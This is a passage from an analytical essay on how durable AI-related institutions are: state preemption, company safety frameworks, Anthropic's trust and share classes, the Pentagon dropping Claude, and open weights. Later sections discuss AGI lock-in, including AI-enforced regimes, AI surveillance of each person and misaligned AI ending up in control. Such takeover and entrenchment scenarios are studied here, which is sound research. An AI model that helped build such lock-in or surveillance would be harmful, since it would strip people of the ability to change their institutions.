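American states have passed many AI laws, which Congress can override with a federal law on the same subject (*preemption*). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, as Taft's *Executive Order 14148* notes. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with a Republican colleague collapsed. An attempt later that year to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed.

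In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which Taft describes as favouring a single national framework over fragmented state rules. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so this one told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and agencies to look for federal funds they could withhold. The state laws stay in force unless judges strike them down or legislators give way, and a future president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

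The moratorium's supporters failed because they had no federal standard to put in place of the state laws, and many senators would not accept having neither. The rules for change were not too strict, since a bill of that kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate and their party had one. The lack of a replacement is also part of why the twice-yearly clock change has lasted. Later proposals tried to supply a federal standard. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

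### Rules that companies wrote for themselves

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A company can usually revise its framework without outside approval.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision 16 months later. The revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks and left it to other company policies. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

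Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer committed the company to pause training regardless of what competitors did, but it kept the testing and added regular public reports on risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the company's October 2026 share prospectus, where Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

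These revisions fit the laboratory findings on groups whose members lose by moving first. A company that pauses alone gives up revenue and may not make anyone safer if others continue. But the companies already knew about their competitors in 2023, so competition does not explain why they made the promises. They may have expected governments or rivals to follow, or thought they would not reach the limits for a long time.

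California has since made such changes harder to hide. Its 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and to explain any material change within 30 days. A company can still weaken its framework. If Congress overrode the law without passing an equivalent, the duty to explain would end.

Company structures have been slower to change than frameworks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.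 The version the attorneys general accepted in October 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company, but let it keep the power to appoint the directors.

The attorneys general thus acted as veto players, preserving nonprofit control of OpenAI but not the profit cap. Their agreement with OpenAI could also change. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

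### The amendment rule of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter. Willison (2026) points out that the company has reworded that purpose, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to humanity's long-term benefit in later charters.

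A purpose clause does little if shareholders can replace any director who takes it seriously. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect directors. The number it could elect rose in steps, reaching three of the five in November 2024. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the trust a "modest experiment" and describes a failsafe that lets shareholders change it if a large enough majority agrees. The required majority rises over time.

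AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds in the 2024 charter. Shareholders could approve a change to the trust's powers by either of two routes:

| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route one: founders' voting shares | A majority | 75% |
| Route one: shares from the first funding round | A majority | 50% |
| Route one: other voting preferred shares | A majority | 75% |
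| Route two: all votes except the trust's | 75% | 85% |

Either route also needed the approval of 75% of the directors, which means four on a board of five. The trust elected three of the five, so at least two of the directors it elected had to agree. Adding the 85% and the 75%, as Tsebelis's index would, gives a score of 1.60, far above the average for democratic constitutions. By this measure, the trust is formally harder to change than most of them.

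The score is misleading in at least two ways. First, shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares, so an 85% threshold is hard to reach if fifty investors hold 2% each, and much easier if two hold 43% each. AI Lab Watch accordingly considers it crucial who holds the shares. Second, the charter is only one of the documents that govern the trust. A separate trust agreement, then unpublished, gave the company and some long-standing shareholders the power to enforce the trust's terms, which they might also be able to use to obstruct.

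Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, before its public share offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the new text that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of shareholders. The paper inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October as an exhibit to its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

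The offering left the trust's power over the board intact and gave new voting powers to the founders and other employees. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control.

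If the old 85% route had applied unchanged to the new votes, nobody could have used it without the founders, because all the other votes come to 49.9%. The founders' special share would have given them 50.1%, so they would have needed another 34.9 percentage points, or 70% of the votes of ordinary shares. Mowshowitz concludes that in the structure Anthropic adopted, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The people who run the company day to day are therefore best placed to change the trust, and the employees' votes become the important check. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a rival loses those votes.

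According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Class F share that gives the founders their power disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven at the company, while the trust's Class T share never expires. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, the Class F share would have about a 10% chance of lapsing within ten years and about a 50% chance within twenty. Founders might leave together after a quarrel, which would make an early end more likely. If the founders stay but a majority cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

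Nobody is known to have tried to abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so its three years of survival show little about how it would fare in a serious dispute. There is a little evidence about how it uses its power. The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice until May 2024. One of the trust's board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence depends almost entirely on which directors they pick.

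### How fast the Pentagon replaced Claude

An AI supplier can become entrenched without any rule to protect it if its customers come to depend on its product. The US Defense Department used Claude for research and intelligence analysis, and Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform. In early 2026 the department asked Anthropic to remove some of its limits on military use. Anthropic refused, saying that Claude might then contribute to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

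Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that by April generals were telephoning small defence start-ups that had previously struggled for attention. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the US Department of Defense was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. On 11 September officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The department had missed its original deadline, the end of August, because so many systems contained Claude.

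Seven months is fast for a large bureaucracy, but conditions made the switch easier. One authority could order everyone to switch, the old and new models could run side by side, and the department had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic in July 2025. A hospital or small agency with one supplier and few engineers might take much longer. The dates also do not show how much the switch cost or whether the replacements work as well.

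On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the wider campaign against Anthropic, including the instruction to other agencies to cut ties with it, but confirmed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A senior official replied that the company was still designated a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in a separate challenge to that designation. Even a complete legal victory would probably not have brought Claude back to the Pentagon, because the department was free to choose other suppliers and had already moved much of its work to them.

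The department removed one supplier but continued to rely on AI. Its analysts did not go back to working as they had before the department adopted Claude, so the degree of return is close to zero.

### Models that can and cannot be withdrawn

Claude and ChatGPT are *hosted* models. They run on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send them requests. The owner can withdraw a hosted model for everyone at once and can later restore it. OpenAI removed the popular model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. After paying users protested, OpenAI restored it to them within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026.

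Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with suitable computers run it. A developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, but other people had copies and put them online. If 1,000 people hold a copy and each is independently 99% likely to delete it on request, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. On average about ten copies would remain, and anyone with one could make more.

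The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, both as an app and as downloadable weights. Within two weeks, Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app had been removed from Italian app stores. The order did not stop Italians from downloading the weights elsewhere.

After a model's weights are published, governments can still punish particular uses of it and stop large cloud companies from offering it, which matters most for models too big to run at home. The model also loses commercial importance as better ones appear. But it keeps the abilities it had at release, so a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so ten years later. A country that first allows publication and then bans it can apply the ban only to later models.

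This gives developers a reason to host a model before publishing its weights. In the earlier example of a legislature weighing a new institution, publishing is like the permanent change and hosting is like the one the legislature could easily repeal. Hosting also lets the developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. The comparison assumes that hosting is as useful as publishing, which many researchers would dispute. Published weights let people study a model closely, adapt it, and keep using it even if its maker wants them to stop.

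### The cases on the five measures

In the table, (O) marks an observed entry and (I) an inferred one. Every entry for counterfactual persistence is inferred, because there have been no close votes on AI rules that researchers could compare decades later.

| Class | Stringency of the rule for change | Survival so far | Counterfactual persistence | Switching cost | Degree of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
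| Executive orders on AI | One signature (O) | 15 months for Biden's order (O) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Partial (O) |
| AI safety institutes | A minister's decision (O) | Three years, under new names (O) | Moderate (I) | Moderate, because of expert staff (I) | Little, as testing continues (O) |
| US state AI laws | An ordinary state or federal law (O) | Outlasted two attempts in Congress (O) | High, if they resemble other state policies (I) | Low (I) | None, as Congress overrode nothing in 2025 (O) |
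| EU AI Act | Three institutions must agree (O) | In force since 2024, high-risk duties postponed (O) | High for the Act, uncertain for the postponed duties (I) | Rises once companies comply (I) | Not yet tested (O) |
| Company safety frameworks | The company alone (O) | 16 to 29 months before a major loosening (O) | Low (I) | Low (I) | Partial (O) |
| Company control structures | Several parties must agree (O) | 6½ years for OpenAI's cap, three so far for Anthropic's trust (O) | Moderate (I) | High, because investors hold contracts (I) | OpenAI's cap gone, nonprofit control kept (O) |
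| Military use of one supplier's model | The customer alone (O) | Ended about seven months after the decision (O) | Low, with several rivals (I) | Moderate (I) | Close to none, as rivals took over (O) |
| Hosted models | The owner alone (O) | Until the owner withdraws them (O) | Low (I) | Low for the owner, higher for users (I) | Can be complete (I) |
| Published weights | No procedure can recall them (O) | Copies outlast withdrawal (O) | High (I) | No price buys back every copy (I) | None for the copies, partial for their use (I) |

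## Would advanced AI make institutions last longer than the record suggests?

Every hazard rate measured so far comes from institutions run by people, who age, forget, quarrel and sometimes overthrow one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and they think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the full essay published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the problem into preserving the goal exactly, carrying it out faithfully, and protecting the institution from disruption.

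### Keeping a goal and acting on it

Judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about problems they never foresaw. The founders of an AI-run institution could discuss thousands of difficult cases with an AI system and store a copy of it for their successors to consult. Digital copies also need not degrade. Suppose a stored file has a 1% chance each year of developing a particular error. If the institution keeps three copies and each year corrects any that differs from the other two, the error will reach a majority about once in 3,400 years. With five copies, it will do so about once in 100,000 years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and extra copies give no protection against a flaw that they all share.

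Faithful execution is harder, because an AI system has to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system whenever an important question comes up. But a system restarted after a century would have to learn about that century before it could judge the question, and this learning might also alter its goals. To detect such changes, the institution could run many copies, give each the facts in a different order, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If some arguments reliably made the copies disagree, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid its systems to consider them or, in the extreme case, halt all philosophical and technological development.

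They argue that an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power could protect itself from enemies by assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell tenfold each decade, which is within the historical range they give, the yearly cost per person would be about $900 after twenty years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

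### Which past causes of instability would weaken

Foreign powers ended Hitler's Reich after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. They can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither danger, but AI does not create one, so its existence is a political assumption.

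Ageing and death force every dictatorship to find successors, who may want something different. Medicine might end ageing, and an AI leader would not age. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. Both could be right if most dictators fall to rivals, while those who are safe from rivals stay until they die. Ending ageing would then matter most for the regimes that are already most durable.

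New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology. It could end sooner if one coalition had so many loyal AI systems that no invention would let a rival overtake it, but that again assumes that one coalition is already dominant.

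Coups usually need soldiers or police to join in or stand aside. A government whose soldiers, police and essential workers were AI systems that shared its goals would not face the danger of their doing so. This assumes that developers solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even then, these systems might protect leaders better than they protect constitutions. Svolik found that democracies become safer from coups with age but not from their own elected leaders, and an AI army could help a president dismantle a constitution unless its designers had made it loyal to the constitution itself.

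The list concerns sovereign governments, so it omits a leading reason laws and agencies end: another party wins an election and lawfully ends them. Congress could vote to abolish an AI-run agency even if the agency did its job perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution could be safe from rebellion and still let the population change it by voting. AI would therefore remove the main danger to ordinary institutions only if the people in charge also prevented them from being changed or ended by vote.

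They argue only that such stability would be feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution that its own founders could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought, in which case early choices would matter less. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, but that their arguments robustly support only a probability of at least 20%.

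### Two causes removed out of three

Suppose three independent causes each have a 1% chance per year of ending an institution. Their combined hazard is about 3% a year, which gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.03, or about 23 years. If AI eliminates two of the causes, the half-life rises to about 69 years. That is a large change for anyone living under the institution, but the institution is still far from permanent. If the remaining cause fell to 0.01% a year, the half-life would be only about 6,900 years. For a half-life of a million years, the combined risk from all causes, including those nobody has thought of, would have to be less than one in 1.4 million each year.

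In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes seven mechanisms by which an institution might gradually approach this. Four would give people more control over the future: institutions run by AGI, indefinite lifespans, the ability to design the next generation's values, and the ability to fix one's own beliefs in place. The other three would reduce disruption: very advanced technology, worldwide concentration of power, and weapons that permanently favour defenders.

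Some of these mechanisms do not need a world government. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them if each could verify what the other's systems would do. If defenders always had the advantage in space, whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a single country might use AI to irrevocably commit itself, for example, to retaliating against an attack even at great cost to its own people.

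Entrenchment is harder to measure if a regime can design its citizens' values. In one of MacAskill's scenarios, a dictator needs no surveillance because the regime has designed its citizens to approve of it. A poll could not distinguish such a regime from a popular government, and like the law against homicide, it would not count as entrenched because nobody would want to change it.

MacAskill also proposes that a government could reach *lock-in escape velocity*, where its leaders secure power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If they have a 5% chance of losing power in each stage, their chance of surviving 17 stages, or 1.3 million years, is 0.95 to the power of 17, about 42%. If the annual risk instead stayed at its first-decade level, half of such governments would fall within about 135 years.

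Even that government is not permanent, because each new stage brings another 5% risk. Its annual hazard approaches zero, but so does its chance of surviving every stage. A government can last for ever only if the hazard falls faster. If the risk per stage halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, about 90% of such governments would last for ever. If the risk per stage stayed at 20%, only about 2% would survive the seventeen stages.

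Nobody has measured these risks. In August 2025, MacAskill named Hungary among the countries whose leaders had recently succeeded in entrenching and extending their power, but Hungarian voters removed theirs eight months later. His overall forecast is more modest than permanent lock-in. He expects the variance in how good the long-run future will be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%, leaving most of the uncertainty in place.

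### Rivals and rot

An institution can pursue its goal perfectly and still lose to a stronger rival. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection to MacAskill's earlier book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias. He points out that cities, firms and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change, and that it is easy to imagine a world where immortals compete. If several AI-run institutions competed, each would have to adapt to the others or shrink, and adapting might mean giving up the goal its founders wanted to preserve.

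Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming one institution is dominant, but Hanson thinks dominance creates another problem. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), he observes that large software systems and legal codes become more tangled as people modify them, until they are very hard to change further. People usually discard old software and write a replacement, but a world government would have no outside competitor to replace it. Suppose rivals and internal decay each cause a hazard of 1% a year. If eliminating rivals doubles the hazard from decay, the total is still 2% a year.

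Hanson's evidence on ageing is mixed. He cites a 2023 study by Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states decayed with time. But he also reports that older firms grow more slowly without being more likely to die, and that constitutions and American agencies eventually become less likely to end in any given year. An institution can therefore decay without ending, and a world government that worked badly might last a very long time because no competitor could take its place. Hanson's argument thus gives more reason to doubt that a world government would work well than to doubt that it would be hard to remove.

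### Goals that nobody can specify

Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. Founders might tell an AI system to preserve democracy without having considered whether AI systems should vote. The system would have to answer that question itself, and error correction would not help because the founders had no intention to recover. Testing helps only with situations that somebody can imagine and simulate.

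Others doubt that intelligent systems have goals of the required kind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligent agents hold several, often inconsistent values that respond to different circumstances, and that language models learn from texts expressing many different human aims. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes the models of its time as rebuilding their objectives from the latest prompt and doing poorly at carrying commitments over. Because it is a conceptual paper about older models, it provides little evidence about what later ones can do.

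Finnveden and colleagues reply that the task is easier than alignment in general. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would not have to keep up with less careful developers, and roughly human-level AI would be enough. Human governments have also been quite stable with staff who only partly share their goals. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI systems would probably end up in control, so the failure would not make institutions reversible again.

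Fixed values could cause trouble even without a dominant institution. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how a population's norms change when people use AI frequently. They warn of value lock-in when the AI's values do not adapt as people's do. A design that protects a goal from drift would then also prevent it from being updated when people really change their minds.

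### Upheaval before stability

AI may accelerate technological change long before there is little left to invent. Suppose new technology normally gives an institution a 1% chance per year of ending, and AI compresses a century of invention into a decade. The chance then rises to about 10% a year, and only about 35% of institutions survive the decade. The survivors might then be very safe. MacAskill thinks the upheaval would give leaders a strong reason to entrench their power, at least temporarily. The same decade could therefore destroy many old institutions and produce a few unusually durable new ones.

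### Forecasts without a precedent

No amount of experience in the near future could confirm the longest forecasts. If no failures occur in *n* institution-years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above about 3/*n* a year. A hundred AI-run institutions that survived for ten years would provide 1,000 institution-years, enough to rule out a constant hazard above 0.3% a year, which corresponds to a half-life of at least 231 years. Showing a half-life of a million years in the same way would take more than four million institution-years without a failure, and we would still have to assume that the future resembled the trial.

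The case for extreme persistence therefore depends on reasoning about causes. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill's earlier claims that society is relatively malleable today and that malleable periods tend to be followed by rigid ones. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably until the ball settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually do so. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is about 63%.

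Both arguments assume that the ball cannot leave at least one slot. If every slot has an exit and the odds never change, the ergodic theorem that Page uses implies that the ball will not stay in any slot forever. We cannot tell from history which assumption is right for AI-run institutions, because people could have ended every government so far.

### AI as an aid to reversal

AI can also make institutions easier to undo, as a recent case in San Francisco suggests. The city's municipal codes and resolutions run to about 16 million words, too many for its lawyers to search by hand. Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (*Code Rot*, 2026) built an AI tool that found 528 reports that the law required city departments to produce. About 40 could not be changed by ordinance, for example because the city charter required them. Lawyers and departments reviewed the rest, and in June 2025 the City Attorney proposed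 deleting or merging 174 of them, or 36%. The city's legislators passed the changes in July 2026.

The tool made the search much faster, but 13 months still passed between proposal and enactment. If research takes 12 months and politics takes 13, eliminating the research only cuts the total from 25 months to 13. Ho and colleagues also chose an easy target, since few people defend an obsolete report and removing one seldom requires changes elsewhere in the code. In an earlier search, the tool found all 113 city commissions that lawyers had already listed and more than 30 others. But a body that voters created to propose closing or merging commissions has struggled to close them.

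Other governments have begun similar work. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a search of 500 million words of state law. New York still required a report on action against "subversive" teachers, under a measure the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967. After this work, New York's governor ordered agencies to remove outdated requirements.

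The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency made bolder claims when it presented an AI tool to the federal housing department in 2025. The slides, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), estimate that the tool would cut the work of repealing one section of a regulation from 30 hours to 1.2. According to the slides, staff had to write three or four sentences to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only one to delete a section that it had marked to keep. The tool's designers therefore made repeal easier partly by requiring more justification for keeping a section than for deleting one, which they could have done without AI.

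There is little sign yet that the tool has led to any repeals. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the documents do not show whether HUD rescinded any rules on the tool's recommendation. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the estimates of how long people take to review public comments were "wildly incorrect". Ho and colleagues note that the tool misread statutes in a pilot. Officials can also refuse to cooperate, and Just Security found that agencies sometimes resisted White House demands to phase out rules indiscriminately.

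Old software is another source of switching costs. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and almost $750 million replacing its core banking system, according to Fortune (2023). Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* says that AI can cut the time needed to update systems written in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, from years to quarters. Anthropic sells the tool it describes. The consultancy BCG warns that small errors in an AI system's analysis can compound across a large codebase and become expensive to fix.

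These examples suggest that AI will do most to shorten the lives of institutions that survive through neglect, such as the executive orders that Reagan revoked in bulk. It will do less against institutions with committed defenders, who can use the same tools to find legal objections or draft a law restoring what their opponents repealed. Advanced AI could therefore make minor rules easier to remove and powerful regimes harder to remove.

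### What early evidence could show

Several of these disagreements concern facts, and relevant evidence could arrive well before AGI does.

| Question | Evidence for longer lives | Evidence for shorter lives |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems keep their goals as they learn? | After months of work, copies still judge test cases as the original does | Their judgments diverge, or depend on the order in which they learned the facts |
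| Does AI concentrate power? | The leading country's advantage keeps growing | Rivals keep catching up |
| Can governments do without human supporters? | AI systems take over military and police work that people could refuse to do | People keep the posts in which a refusal can stop the government |
| Do systems maintained by AI rot? | Old software and legal codes stay cheap to adapt | Changes get more expensive until somebody replaces the whole system |
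| Does AI help people to reverse contested institutions? | Repeals are confined to rules that nobody defends | Repeals of well-defended rules also become faster and more common |

Some of these tests would be more informative if the AI systems failed them than if they passed. If copies of a system drifted apart within months, an institution that relied on them would need constant correction to last a century, but copies that kept agreeing during the test might still diverge in year fifty. Evidence on concentration of power would be more useful, because Finnveden and colleagues' argument for protection from disruption assumes the institution is already dominant. If no country or company gains a lasting lead, the argument would have to depend on treaties or on weapons that favour defenders, and AI-run institutions would still face rivals.
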